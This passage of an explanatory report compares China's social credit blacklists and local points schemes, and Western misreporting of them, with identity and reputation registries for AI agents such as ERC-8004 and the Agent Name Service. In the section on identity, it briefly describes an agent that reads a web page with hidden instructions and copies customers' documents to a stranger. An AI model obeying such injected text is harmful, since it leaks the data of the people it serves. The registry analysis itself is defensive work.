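Lenders' credit scores also combine different kinds of information, such as missed payments and length of credit history, to predict one outcome, whether a borrower will repay. Lenders can check that prediction against what happens, but the city scores had no such test. Xiamen adapted the model behind FICO, the American credit score, but used different variables, including whether people showed "behaviors that care about others". Fuzhou measured "employment strength", meaning how conscientious someone was at work. Digital Asia Hub's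 researcher found only brief descriptions of these categories in the apps. It is hard to see what evidence could have shown that a resident's score was wrong.

Scores also depended on who had the chance to earn points and what the government wanted that year. City Z gave more points to people with higher incomes and more education. During the pandemic, Meritown added a 10-point penalty for not wearing a mask and a 100-point reward for helping with disease control. The same score could therefore mean different things before and after the change, even for someone whose behaviour hadn't changed.

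Von Blomberg also criticises points for separating the offence from the punishment. A speeding fine punishes speeding, but Gao's D rating exposed him to restrictions on borrowing and government jobs because he had complained too often about his mother's treatment. Blacklists share this problem, since everyone on a list faces the same penalties, but the list's name usually indicates what its members did. A score for AI agents that averaged honesty, speed and security would be as hard to interpret as Gao's D.

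### Why the government reined in the points

Criticism began within China almost as soon as Suining published its lists. The *Southern Metropolis Daily*, a newspaper known for its investigations, published a scathing article after the county gave it exclusive interviews. Other critics compared the grades to the "good citizen certificates" that Japanese occupying forces had issued during the war. One article Knight cites argued in its title that a government rating of citizens' morality violated the spirit of the constitution. According to von Blomberg, state media also criticized the system. Critics objected, among other things, that the county judged citizens more strictly than officials and gave lower scores to people who filed complaints.

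Suining's officials defended the scores as "scientifically calculated" and published a 10,000-word reply, which they took down several days later. They kept the system running, although English-language reports often said they had closed it. They dropped some deductions and withheld the details from the press. By 2014, 85 per cent of residents had a score.

The broader objection was that cities had stretched the idea of credit too far. Caixin Global's *In Depth* (2019) described local scores as an "everything bucket". In it, Wang Lu, a former central bank official, recalled that a 2006 policy document had focused on loans, taxes, contracts and product quality.

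The central government began limiting the scores in 2019. That year, according to a Chinese news report that Knight cites, the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency that leads the social credit system, announced that cities could use personal points to reward people but not to punish them. In November 2020, Premier Li Keqiang chaired a cabinet meeting on restricting untrustworthy people and firms, and guidance the following month narrowed the grounds for listing and the penalties for it. These steps came before the retreat from compulsory points that MERICS recorded in May 2022.

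The rules have since become more uniform nationally. On 31 March 2025 the Party and the cabinet issued a guideline with 23 measures, including unified credit rules, according to ChoZan's *China's Social Credit System in 2025*. The guideline leaves cities less room to set their own standards, but it does not necessarily end voluntary reward schemes. It is unclear how many of these schemes were still running in 2026. Suining won approval in November 2022 as a provincial pilot for new forms of credit management, which need not involve points.

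## What Western reporting got wrong about social credit

Much Western reporting treated the court list and the local points schemes as parts of one national system that scored every citizen. Two examples from late 2018 contain most of the errors. Carney's documentary *Leave No Dark Corner*, which the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC) first showed on 18 September, presented social credit as part of what the broadcaster called China's digital dictatorship. On 4 October, in *On the Administration's Policy toward China*, US Vice President Pence (2018) told a Washington think tank that China's rulers aimed to have "an Orwellian system premised on controlling virtually every facet of human life" by 2020, which he called the "Social Credit Score".

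### A single score for every citizen

The ABC article that accompanied the film described social credit as "like a personal scorecard for each of China's 1.4 billion citizens". The idea was at least two years old by then. MCLC's *Social credit system relies on big data*, a press report shared on a university mailing list in October 2016, described an ambition to collect everything available online about China's companies and citizens and "assign each of them a score".

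China has no such score. Horsley pointed out in *China’s Orwellian social credit score isn’t real*, a reply to Pence first published in *Foreign Policy*, that the "universal social credit codes" the government gives companies are ID numbers for purposes such as registration and tax, not ratings. The official database also didn't cover everyone in 2018. Adults were unlikely to be in it if they ran no business, had no loan or credit card, and hadn't broken the law or defaulted on a court judgment.

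Critics of the myth differ slightly on whether the central government ever considered scoring people. Daum wrote in *Untrustworthy* in June 2019 that neither the 2014 plan that launched the system nor any other high-level legal document mentioned a social credit score. But Brussee found in *China's social credit score* that in late 2016 the State Council, China's cabinet, said it would "explore the establishment of a personal integrity score management system". The two accounts are compatible only because the State Council called it a "personal integrity score" instead of a social credit score. The central government did consider scoring individuals, but by 2019 it had decided that scores could not be used to punish them.

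People in China can also have several unrelated scores. *Beyond Trust and Authoritarian Surveillance* (Szwajnoch, 2025), a dissertation based on central and local documents, describes a "Personal Ecology Score" and a points system for teachers in the city of Lishui, and a separate credit evaluation for the surrounding province of Zhejiang. Some of the evaluations Szwajnoch examined add points for bad behaviour, some deduct them, and others only give a grade from A to E. Nobody could simply combine the results, and the information often seems to stay with the department that collected it.

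Official ratings matter more for companies. Brussee reported that regulators planned to grade firms from A to D nationwide and use the grades to decide how closely to supervise each one. Zhejiang already gave firms an "overall credit score", and Alibaba, the e-commerce group, had the highest possible score despite its monopolistic behaviour. This suggests a broad score can miss the conduct a regulator most needs to know about.

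### Cameras, AI and live updates

The ABC article predicted that cameras with facial recognition, body scanning and location tracking would watch every citizen, and that scores would update in real time. In its hypothetical example, a shopper loses points for buying too much alcohol and gains a few for buying nappies.

*Global AI Ethics* (2019), a review of AI's social effects, found that the data used in social credit evaluations did not include facial recognition or AI. In Asia Society's *'The Confusion is a Feature, not a Bug!’*, Daum and Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explained that most of the data came from existing administrative records, such as permits and penalties, and that under the rules, officials were to compile them in ordinary spreadsheets. MERICS similarly found officials using Excel and the messaging app WeChat. According to Szwajnoch, even the evaluations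 that scored individuals were often periodic and did not track behaviour in real time.

Some officials had wanted to go further, and early pilots tried to use data on everyday behaviour, but MERICS reports that most of these plans came to nothing. Officials in the city of Weihai left out jaywalking and parking fees, and Suzhou never carried out its plan to penalise video gamers. In January 2021 the legislature revised the law on administrative penalties, and MERICS reads the revision as requiring a person to evaluate evidence collected digitally.

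Carney's film was right that China's government watches people on a huge scale. MERICS describes nationwide camera networks and a police data platform in Xinjiang, where the government has detained large numbers of Uyghurs. These programmes are separate from social credit, and more secretive and invasive. The film also covered Xinjiang, so viewers could easily conclude that a citizen score was behind the detentions.

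### Sesame Credit as the state's system

Sesame Credit is a commercial score run by Ant Financial, a payments company affiliated with Alibaba. Customers opt in, and those with high scores can borrow more easily or rent a car without a deposit. Unlike the government's records, the score takes shopping and social behaviour into account.

The blog post *China's New Dystopian Citizen Rating System* (Miessler, 2015) presented Sesame Credit as a system that China had launched to rate its citizens, including on their political beliefs. Three years later, the ABC article made a similar mistake. It reported that Dandan Fan, a marketing professional, had a Sesame score of 770 out of 800 and concluded that she was "very much the loyal Chinese citizen". The article also mentioned a government pilot that scored people out of 800. This may have been Sesame Credit, since the best-documented city schemes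 used a 1,000-point scale.

The confusion had some basis in policy. As Horsley explains, the central bank in 2015 allowed eight companies, including Sesame Credit, to seek licences as credit reporting agencies, which collect borrowers' histories for lenders. None qualified, and in 2018 the bank instead licensed a new agency, Baihang Credit, with the eight companies as shareholders. A reporter in 2015 could reasonably have expected Sesame Credit to join the official system, but that expectation was out of date by the time of the film.

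Even with a licence, Sesame Credit would have belonged to only one part of social credit. Daum divides the system into financial credit reporting, the enforcement of laws through blacklists, and moral education, which includes the local points schemes. The three have different aims and methods. A person with an excellent repayment record could still be on a regulator's blacklist, and a low score in a city scheme would not in itself put anyone on the court list.

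### Travel bans for low scores

According to the ABC article, people with the lowest scores could be "banned from travel". Its main example was Liu Hu, a journalist who could not book a high-speed train because a court had blacklisted him after he lost a defamation case. The article attributed this to his low score, although it also mentioned the case.

The article also said that about 10 million people had been punished "in the trial areas of social credit". That figure was probably the court list's running total, which was close to 10 million that spring but counted entries nationwide, not people in trial areas.

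Some travel bans came from the railways' own blacklist rather than from the courts. CHRGJ's *Social Credit in China*, a 2021 article from a human rights centre at New York University, reports that anyone caught smoking on a high-speed train faced a six-month ban from trains. Daum's claim that travel restrictions were "essentially unique" to the court list was therefore slightly too strong, although the railway ban didn't involve a score either.

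Someone barred because of a low score would have to work out which of many actions had lowered it, while a blacklisted debtor or someone banned for smoking can at least be told the reason.

### A launch in 2020

Nonprofit Quarterly (2017) reported that China planned to launch a national "trust score" in 2020. Pence and the ABC also gave that date. The date comes from the Chinese State Council's *Planning Outline for the Construction of a Social Credit System (2014-2020)* (2014), in which 2020 is the end of a planning period. By then the government wanted to have "basically" established the necessary laws, standards and record-sharing, and to have rewards and punishments fully working.

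No single system launched that year. The court list had been running since 2013, and other parts were still unfinished after the deadline. Daum and Schaefer judged that most of the plan had been carried out, but MERICS found that one of the plan's central goals, information sharing between agencies, had not been met. The government was also still working on a national social credit law, a draft of which was released in November 2022 (Yang, *China just announced a new social credit law. Here’s what it means*).

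Pence also quoted a line from what he called the system's "official blueprint", which said the trustworthy could "roam everywhere under heaven" while people who lost their credit would struggle to move at all. Mapping China's *The Social Credit System* (2019) attributes the line to Xi Jinping and cites a document from 2017, three years after the plan. Wherever it first appeared, the slogan was official, and it made the system sound much more complete than it was.

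### How the errors arose and spread

The 2014 plan described the government's own honesty as the "crux" of the credit system and then covered businesses, with sections on mine safety, food, lending, tax and pricing. It was easy to misread because it also called for a system "covering the entire society" and for files on the honesty of civil servants. Translation added to the confusion. According to Horsley, the Chinese term for credit reporting often appears in English as "credit scoring", which makes a record of past loans sound like a rating.

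Reporters then filled the gaps. The 2016 report that MCLC passed on acknowledged that the government hadn't explained how it would compile the scores. The reporter treated this as a missing detail, but it was also a reason to doubt there would be any score. The local pilots seemed to show how scoring would work, because Rongcheng and a few other cities did add and deduct points, and readers could easily mistake their rules for national ones.

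Many outlets also relied on one another. Nonprofit Quarterly based its article on a report in *Wired UK*. Jefferson's *No, China isn't Black Mirror* (2018) collected nearly identical headlines comparing China to an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which people rate one another. ChinaTalk's *Blending Fact and Fiction* reports that Al Jazeera, the Canadian broadcaster CBC and the Dutch programme *EenVandaag* reused material from the ABC film. A technology journalist told Dutch viewers that people lost points for jaywalking and social media posts. When challenged, he said he couldn't read Chinese and had relied mainly on English sources.

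Better information was available eight months before the film, when China Digital Times' *Jeremy Daum on China's Social Credit System* (2018) summarised Daum's criticisms of the coverage in January. ChinaTalk's writer says he told journalists from the Belgian newspaper *De Morgen* and from *The Spectator* that there was no general score, and that both described one anyway. This is only his account, and he was also wrong to tell the *Spectator* journalist that only one or two local experiments used scores, since the later count of city schemes was 19.

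The errors also reached specialists. Szwajnoch found dystopian accounts in highly reputable journals, and *The Road to Digital Unfreedom*, in the *Journal of Democracy*, described a nationwide system "intended to assess the conduct of every Chinese citizen". It is harder to establish how common such claims were, because Daum, Horsley and Brussee worked from Chinese documents and prominent examples and did not count articles or measure what share was wrong.

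Daum argued on The Spectator's podcast *Chinese Whispers* that the myth appealed to people because it drew on fears of uncontrolled technology and surveillance. He described Western coverage as "coverage of us, seen through a mirror of China". Brussee likewise thinks people often use social credit as a metaphor for a threat at home. By 2021 social credit had also become a joke. Vice traced a "+15 social credit" meme from Russia to Instagram, Reddit and YouTube, where related videos drew millions of views.

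### Corrections that go too far

Human Rights Watch's *China’s Chilling ‘Social Credit’ Blacklist*, from December 2017, wrongly claimed that the government was rating citizens on everything from shopping habits to online speech. But it also accurately documented harm to Liu Hu and a lawyer, Li Xiaolin, whom courts had blacklisted in disputes over apologies without notifying them. Readers who learn that the claim about ratings was false could mistakenly dismiss these cases too.

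Some rebuttals encourage that mistake. In *Correcting the record on China's 'social credit system'*, published in the state-run *China Daily*, Najmehchi (2019) called Western reporting "inaccurate at best and a total fabrication at worst", although part of the Human Rights Watch article was accurate. In *Debunking the Myth of China's "Social Credit" Dystopia*, Abt denied that China had any social credit system meant to force citizens into government-approved behaviour, but Rongcheng's penalties for petitioners had exactly that purpose. According to MERICS, officials in Inner Mongolia also threatened to blacklist parents who took their children out of school because of a new Mandarin curriculum.

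Defenders also point to the system's popularity. *Global AI Ethics* reported that the Chinese public generally saw it as good for society. But *Media framing and public support for China's social credit system* (Xu, Krueger and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that people support it because they know little about it. *Protecting society from itself* (Steinhardt and Göbel, 2026) examined more than 1,500 items from Chinese social media and found that the state had some success in presenting the system as protection against a society without norms. People can approve of that goal and still fear the blacklists, and in a Chinese newspaper survey cited by MERICS, 83.9 per cent of respondents were afraid of being blacklisted without knowing it.

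### The criticisms that survive

Daum and Horsley offer a more careful defence, that social credit mostly enforces existing laws. This is broadly correct for the national blacklists, but how reassuring it is depends on the laws. Horsley notes that China prohibits reporting on protests, spreading online rumours and, in Xinjiang, growing "abnormal beards". CHRGJ argues that blacklists increase the consequences of repressive laws like these, even if officials apply them exactly as written. Daum agrees that unjust laws may be the real problem.

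Officials have also used the lists for conduct that has little to do with honesty or debt. During the pandemic, Anqing blacklisted someone for "causing panic" by posting a video of an ambulance collecting a suspected Covid patient, and other cities listed people for not wearing masks. Chinese media criticised several of these listings as arbitrary. MERICS also found that a company that failed to pay a fine of 600 yuan (about $85) could be put on the same blacklist as firms that had defaulted on loans of a billion yuan.

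Horsley also writes that agencies did not always notify people or let them contest a listing, and that some people still faced restrictions after paying their debts. In one case, a university wrongly refused a student because of his father's unpaid bank loan. CHRGJ reports that smaller and less prominent cities tended to adopt more aggressive scoring schemes than places like Shanghai, which had legislated limits.

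These problems affected a small share of people. In 28 model cities, MERICS counted just over 700,000 blacklisted people and companies, equal to about 0.5 per cent of the population. The system was therefore much less intrusive for most residents than the myth suggested, though this figure doesn't show what it was like for those on the lists.

The hardest criticism to assess is about where social credit is heading. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, describes social credit as part of the Communist Party's long effort to automate its management of society. Evidence that officials use spreadsheets doesn't refute this claim, which is about what the Party wants. MERICS agrees that the government intends to integrate far more data. But the political scientist Chenchen Zhang told CHRGJ that a national citizen score was unlikely and would lack support from the public and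 the central bank. The retreat from compulsory points supports Zhang's view.

### What the myth means for agent registries

The court list has no score, judges apply published rules to decide who goes on it, and anyone can search it. It failed when people didn't know they were listed, when penalties reached their relatives, and when a correction in one database didn't reach another. Someone who designed a registry for AI agents in response to the myth would probably avoid a single overall score, secret monitoring and automated punishment. These are sensible precautions, but they would not have prevented the court list's failures.

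A simple blacklist for agents could fail in the same ways. Suppose one marketplace bans a translation agent over a complaint and three others copy the entry. If the first marketplace then finds that the complaint was false and lifts its ban, no mechanism prompts the others to lift theirs. Horsley describes a similar case, in which a man applied for a credit card and learned that his bank had never heard about his removal from a blacklist.

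Daum also warns that if people think of China as the extreme case, anything less invasive can seem acceptable by comparison. The operator of a shared blacklist could truthfully say that the list is nothing like a citizen score and still offer no way to appeal.

Continuous scoring is more realistic for AI agents than it ever was for Chinese citizens. Chinese officials had to gather records from reluctant agencies, often by hand, whereas a marketplace can automatically log every message and payment an agent sends through it. If the registry links each agent to its operator, the logs behind the score could become a detailed record of what a person buys, reads and asks for.

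## Choosing what a registry entry attaches to

Suppose a marketplace decides to ban the translation agent that took the furniture importer's $35 and delivered nonsense, and must choose what to list in the registry entry. Listing a payment address would do little, since the seller can create another in seconds. Listing the language model behind the agent would also ban every honest seller who uses that model. The company behind the agent is a better target, but only if someone checked the company's name when the agent registered.

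Much of the current work follows *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024), which predates the agent markets. The paper proposes giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, its own identifier, which others could use to look up information about it. It compares this to aircraft, where an identifier picks out one particular Boeing 747 and also leads to information about others of the same type. A user could then check whether a system had a safety certificate, and an investigator could find out whom to investigate after an incident.

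*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) gives a longer list of what an identity should link: an operator, a service address, a model or software version, authority over a wallet, permitted tasks and evidence of past behaviour. Current registries record only some of these and verify fewer.

### Six possible anchors

| Anchor | What it proves | What replacing it costs | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic key or wallet | The same key is in use as last time | Almost nothing | No name, but a public blockchain shows every payment |
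| Internet domain | Someone controls that web address | Roughly $10 to $20 a year; a subdomain is free | Little, if the registrar hides the owner's details |
| Running instance | The request comes from one particular process | Nothing | Which task it was doing, and often for whom |
| Model or software version | Which software the agent runs, if anyone can check | Anything from changing a setting to retraining a model | Little about people, possibly trade secrets |
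| Legally identified operator | Which person or firm is answerable | For a firm, setting up another; for a person, close to impossible | A legal name, usually with documents |
| Verified human | One distinct person stands behind the agent | Another person's cooperation | Biometric or social data at enrolment, though not always a name |

A key is a secret number used to sign messages, and anyone can check the signatures against a matching public number. It is the easiest anchor to verify but the weakest evidence of who is responsible, because the signatures look the same even if the translator's operator sells the key, shares it with a partner or has it stolen.

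An entry attached to a running instance has the opposite problem, because it can be very precise but useless a few minutes later. In its article *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture*, Infosys, which sells such systems, describes checking the code and the machine it runs on, then issuing the instance a short-lived credential. This helps trace a fault to the copy that caused it, but banning that copy doesn't stop the operator from starting another.

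Model versions are hard to check from outside. The importer's agent only sends and receives text, so it has to take the seller's word for which model did the work. Some processors can sign a statement of what code they are running, but this helps only if the seller uses one. Even if the version number is reliable, a registry entry attached to it covers many unrelated operators. It makes sense to warn buyers about a version with a known defect, but many of its operators will have done nothing wrong.

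The last two anchors are easy to confuse. A legal identity check establishes who the operator is. A proof of personhood can show that a distinct human is involved without naming them, and it mainly prevents one person from posing as many customers. It doesn't show that the person will answer for what the agent does, and people can rent out their credentials.

Many users skip all of this and let an agent log in as them. NIST criticised this practice in an earlier post in its series on agent identity because it undermines accountability. Both act through the person's account, so the service cannot distinguish the person's actions from the agent's.

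Official bodies have mostly been working out which of these anchors they mean. In the February concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked what metadata an agent's identity needs. According to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, NIST also asked whether the identity should be fixed or change with each task, and whether to tie it to hardware, software or an organisation. Booth and three co-authors followed in October with design tenets for systems that manage agent identities.

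Flanagan reported that two Internet Engineering Task Force working groups discussed software and running instances in a joint session in November. One group maintains OAuth, the standard that lets a person give an application limited access to an account elsewhere. The other, WIMSE, works on identities for running software. The difficulty arose because people had not always been precise about whether the identifier OAuth gives each client application refers to the software or to a running instance. A third group met to discuss tracing what agents do with authority delegated to them. Flanagan expects that choosing between the available mechanisms and deciding what information they should carry will be at least as hard as building them.

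### ERC-8004's transferable token

The first draft of the *ERC-8004* standard (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) required each agent to register an internet domain and a blockchain address. Users had to check for themselves that the domain belonged to the agent, because a blockchain cannot access a website's contents unless an outside party reports them.

A later draft on Ethereum's standards site dropped the domain requirement and made each entry a token like those used to trade digital art. To register the translator, its operator sends a request from a wallet to the registry, a program on the blockchain. The registry issues the next number and gives that wallet the token, whose owner officially owns the agent. The agent's full identifier combines the blockchain, the registry's address and the number.

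The token contains very little and points to a description file kept elsewhere, for example on an ordinary web server. The file gives the agent's name, what it does and the addresses where others can reach it, and it can list the agent's registrations on other blockchains. It can also list the methods of establishing trust that the agent supports. If the file lists none, the entry only helps others find the agent. An operator can register without a file and add one later.

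This arrangement lets an operator move to a new server or change prices without losing the identifier. It also lets the operator change the description after buyers have started relying on it. The blockchain records each change to the pointer, but if the pointer is a normal web address, the operator can rewrite the file at that address without leaving a trace on the chain.

A sale is harder to deal with. If the translator's owner sells its token to a fraudster after two years of good work, the identifier and any feedback attached to it stay the same. The registry's one safeguard, described by the explainer site RNWY, is that a transfer erases the payment address, so the new owner has to prove control of a wallet before adding one. That protects payments, but the fraudster still keeps the translator's reputation. Because transfers are public, a cautious customer could ignore feedback from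 before the latest one. However, the seller can avoid a recorded transfer by leaving the token in its wallet and giving the fraudster the wallet's secret key.

Operators who want a stronger anchor can link an agent's registry entry to a name in ENS, a service that gives readable names to blockchain addresses. The entry lists the name, and software then checks whether the name's holder has published a record for that exact entry. An impostor can list a well-known name, but the check fails because the name's holder has not published a matching record.

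The Ethereum standard states that the registry can tie a file to an agent but cannot guarantee that the advertised capabilities work or are "non-malicious". Gatta and colleagues similarly argue that a blockchain's fully public history does not make anyone accountable if the owner of the identity is unknown.

### The Agent Name Service and its domains

The Agent Name Service (ANS) bases an agent's identity on a domain name, which ERC-8004 made optional. According to the service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, ANS connects domain names, certificates and public records so that agents can check whom they are communicating with. Its specifications are still drafts, but developers can already run a reference version.

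A translation company that owns example.com might register its agent as "ans://v1.0.0.translate.example.com". The name includes the version number, so version 1.1.0 would have a separate name under the same domain. A registration authority handles the application. A certificate, a signed statement of the kind web browsers rely on, ties the name to a key. The registration then goes into a transparency log, a public record designed so that its keeper cannot alter old entries without being detected.

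When the importer's agent contacts the translator, it can check that the name belongs to the domain, that the registration is current and that the other party holds the right key. The log also issues a receipt for each registration, and software can verify that receipt offline.

A domain is a better anchor than a bare key when buyers already know the company. A fraudster can register a similar address but cannot pass as example.com without taking control of it. The advantage is much smaller for an unknown seller, because a new domain costs less than the translation. A domain's owner can also create any number of subdomains for free. A blacklist would therefore need to cover the whole domain, unless the domain belongs to a hosting platform that gives subdomains to unrelated customers.

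Sine (2026), in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, makes larger claims for ANS, writing that businesses can use it to verify who operates an agent, whether its software matches the registered version and whether the ownership or software has changed. Sine is chief strategy and legal officer of GoDaddy, which contributed to the standard and sells domain names. *Fortune*, which published the article, disclosed the company's role in the standard. GoDaddy does not own ANS, which is now a Linux Foundation project, but as a registrar it would still gain if every agent needed a domain.

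Sine's main example is a company that uses an agent to choose suppliers. One of the suppliers buys the agent, keeps its software and domain name, and nudges it to recommend the supplier's own products. This is a realistic danger, but the three checks would not catch it, because the domain would be the same, the registration could still be current, and the new owner would have the key. Detecting the sale requires someone to record who controls the operator and update the record when that changes. Checking the software is similarly difficult because "v1.0.0" is a label, and a customer who cannot inspect the running code has no direct way of knowing what code the label refers to.

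Agent Name Service's own site is more modest. It states that ANS establishes identity and that applications "still decide what a peer may do".

### What people registered under ERC-8004

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* examines how people use ERC-8004. Xiong and colleagues collected all 173,473 registrations on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains from the launch in early 2026 to 13 May.

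| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No description file set | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid file | 29% | 83% | 27% |
| Valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Registered in batches | 48.3% | under 0.1% | 7.8% |
| Owned by the top 1% of wallets | 58.5% | 12.1% | 54.9% |

The fourth row implies that roughly 12,000 agents, or about 7 per cent, had a valid file and offered a service. Even this may be too high, because the classification counted agents whose files declared a service, which does not show that anything answered at the address. The study's summary nevertheless calls these services "live".

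Most of the other entries were never likely to become active. On Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain, over 90 per cent of agents that registered without a file and added one later did so within a day, so an entry that has been empty for a week will probably stay empty.

An empty entry is not evidence of fraud, because an operator may reserve an identifier before the agent is ready, much as companies buy domains they don't yet use. Xiong and colleagues object that the registry does not distinguish a reserved identifier from a working agent. They recommend a single standard test of whether an agent is live, and want search tools to hide any entry that fails and give it no reputation.

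Batch registration explains part of the volume on Ethereum, where 446 transactions, 2.6 per cent of the total, created 15,607 agents. The largest created 182 at once. Ownership was highly unequal on Ethereum and Base, with Gini coefficients of 0.733 and 0.708 respectively. A coefficient of 0 means every wallet owns the same number of agents, and one close to 1 means a single wallet owns nearly all of them.

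Those figures describe wallets, which are a poor guide to operators because one operator can use many wallets and one wallet can hold agents for many operators. An account linked to a platform called Nookplot received 6,975 agents on Base and passed 6,909 of them on to separate addresses, because it was registering agents for others. Another platform, Olas, kept 605 tokens for different services in one shared contract. Banning everything one wallet owned could therefore affect hundreds of unrelated agents.

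BNB Smart Chain looks much more equal, with a Gini coefficient of 0.133, but two templates accounted for 85.2 per cent of the agents there that had a usable description. One explanation is that a few scripts registered agents through thousands of wallets, although many people using the same popular tool would produce the same pattern. The registry doesn't record enough to distinguish between these explanations.

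Very few agents had a stronger anchor. Xiong and colleagues checked for a file at the standard ".well-known" location on a web domain, and the check succeeded for 1.9 per cent of agents on Base, 1.2 per cent on Ethereum and almost none on BNB Smart Chain. Only 629 agents declared registrations on more than one of the main blockchains, and nobody had verified those links. An agent banned on one chain could therefore reappear on another, usually with nothing in the registry to connect the two entries.

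*Agent-to-Agent Finance* cites a second study, by Mafrur and Khusumanegara, which also found many registrations and little activity. The standard is young, and May's figures may not describe the registry in December, but they show what to expect when registration is cheap and requires no proof.

### Identity without intent

Reyzelman objects that knowing who someone is doesn't tell you whether to let them in, and this applies to both designs. Suppose the importer's agent confirms that the translator belongs to a properly registered company in Warsaw. The company may still be dishonest, or it may be honest but its agent may have read a web page with hidden instructions to copy customers' documents to a stranger. The identity check would give the same result in each case.

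The usual reply is that identity also makes consequences possible after something goes wrong. Flanagan considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents. If an agent spends more than its user allowed, someone has to work out who was involved, what authority each of them had and what they did, and needs an identifier to connect those findings to.

This reply is convincing when the identifier leads to someone who can pay or who would lose business, but much less so when it is a new wallet, as it can be under ERC-8004. The objection also still holds for a first purchase, when the seller has no history. A buyer who treats "identity verified" as a sign of honesty misunderstands what the registry checked.

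A service can sometimes avoid the question. Flanagan points out that it may need to know only whether an agent has permission to do something. The translator doesn't have to learn who the importer is if the importer's agent can show that it is allowed to spend up to $60.

### What privacy costs a blacklist

Flanagan's privacy worry, that services could link a person's agents, concerns people who use agents more than those who sell through them. Agents can reveal more than web browsing does because their requests may include the user's purpose and limits. An ordinary visit to an airline's website shows that someone is interested in flying, while an agent might also pass on the passenger's budget and reason for the trip.

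Two replies avoid making buyers publish who they are. One is to use a different identifier for each service. The other is for the registry to keep the operator's legal name confidential unless misconduct is proven.

Both have drawbacks for anyone who wants to share a blacklist. If a seller has a separate identifier on each of three marketplaces, the first can ban it but cannot tell the other two whom to look for. With proof that a distinct human is behind each identifier, a marketplace could allow each person only one account and make its own ban last, but the other marketplaces still couldn't recognize the seller. A confidential legal name lets marketplaces share the ban, but someone has to hold the names, and a leak would expose everyone at once.

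A registry could reduce the conflict by treating buyers and sellers differently. Businesses that sell to strangers already give their names to tax offices and trade registers, so requiring a seller's agent to have an identified operator would add little exposure for most of them. A buyer who pays in advance poses much less risk to the seller and could usually remain pseudonymous. This division works less well for private individuals who occasionally sell a service through an agent, and for agents that both buy and sell.

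### Chinese ID numbers and replaceable companies

Chinese courts can attach an entry to a better identifier than any available to an agent registry. The entry for Chen, the indebted decorator, includes her identity card number, which stays the same if she moves house or changes her phone, and which banks and railways already ask for.

A registry entry is easier to evade when it attaches to a company. If Chen's debt belonged to a company, she could trade through another one, whose number would have no debts attached. The legal representative named in the entry may not be the person who controls the company, and the spending restrictions reach whoever does control it only if the court can identify them.

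An agent registry that accepts companies as operators has the same gap, and it is probably wider. China's courts deal mostly with firms registered in China, whose registration numbers all come from one government. A translation agent's operator could be a company in any country, including a country that doesn't publish who owns its companies. The registry should therefore record both the company and the person who controls it, and list the agent's keys, domains and versions under them. The record would then stay in place if the operator dropped a wallet or a domain. The registry could keep the person's name out of the public entry and use it only to check whether a new applicant is someone it has already banned.

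## Collecting reputation records that mean something

Once a registry has identified the party an entry describes, it needs evidence of how that party behaved. The easiest evidence to collect is reports from the party's customers. ERC-8004 collects these reports in a Reputation Registry, which has run long enough for researchers to measure what happens when anyone can contribute.

### How feedback enters the registry

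Suppose the furniture importer's agent tries to warn others about the useless translation. It sends the registry a transaction with the translator's identifier, a number and two optional tags, which are short labels for what the number measures. The registry rejects the report if it comes from the translator's owner or an operator the owner has approved, and accepts it from anyone else. According to Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026), a guide by a blockchain infrastructure company, the registry takes the rater's address from the transaction itself, so nobody can post under another wallet's address without its key. Raters can use a wallet created a minute ago, and they don't have to put down a deposit or show that they bought anything.

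The number can be positive or negative and have up to 18 decimal places. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* gives example tags, including "starred" for quality out of 100, "responseTime" in milliseconds and "revenues" in dollars. Raters can also invent tags and use whatever scale they want, so 560 might mean a response time of 560 milliseconds or revenue of $560.

A report can link to a file kept elsewhere, with details of the task and proof of payment, but the registry doesn't require or check this file. Raters can revoke their reports, and anyone can attach a reply.

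The registry gives agents no official score. Software can query it for the average of reports from chosen raters under a chosen tag, and websites that list agents calculate their own scores. Quicknode's site counts only values between 0 and 100 under approved tags and gives less weight to feedback from wallets with little history. Two sites can therefore show different scores for the same translator using the same records.

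Earlier versions of the standard were stricter. In the August 2025 draft by De Rossi and colleagues, an agent that accepted a job had to authorise the client's feedback in advance. A later draft on Ethereum's standards site kept this rule and limited scores to between 0 and 100. The version now running has neither restriction. Requiring authorisation would have kept out strangers and rivals, but it would also have let the translator choose its own reviewers, and a dishonest one could have authorised only wallets it controlled. Even according to the later draft, the rule only partly reduced spam.

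### Four conditions for a trustworthy score

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* also covers about 155,000 feedback records from the same three blockchains and period as the registrations described earlier. Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that an average score must meet before a buyer can rely on it, and found that the registry met none of them.

The values in reputation records have to measure the same thing on the same scale. On Base, 730 of the 764 records with values above 100 were revenue figures. Filtering by tag doesn't solve the problem, because people use the same tag differently. The 19 Ethereum records tagged "review" had a median of 4, but a quarter of them were 86 or higher, apparently because some raters scored out of 5 and others out of 100. All 957 Base records tagged "miner-vouch" had a value of 1, which probably meant "yes" but would count as a very low rating if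 averaged with scores out of 100.

No single report should be able to determine the result. The registry's summary function uses the mean, which an attacker can move to any value with one extreme rating. If an agent has *n* ratings with a mean of *m*, a new rating of (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm* changes the mean to *t*. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings and a mean of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000, well within the range the registry accepts, would have reduced its score to zero.

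Each report should come from a real interaction. At least 98.7 per cent of records on every chain had neither a payment proof nor a link to a task. Some raters might have been customers who didn't attach evidence, so Xiong and colleagues also checked whether reviewers on Base had ever sent a payment of the kind x402 uses. Only 6.2 per cent had, and they wrote 5.1 per cent of the feedback. The other reports may still be real, since a customer could have paid in another way or used a free service. Under SATI's guide, monitoring companies are also expected to test whether agents respond, which they can do honestly without buying anything. But a reader of the registry can't tell these raters from people who never contacted the agent.

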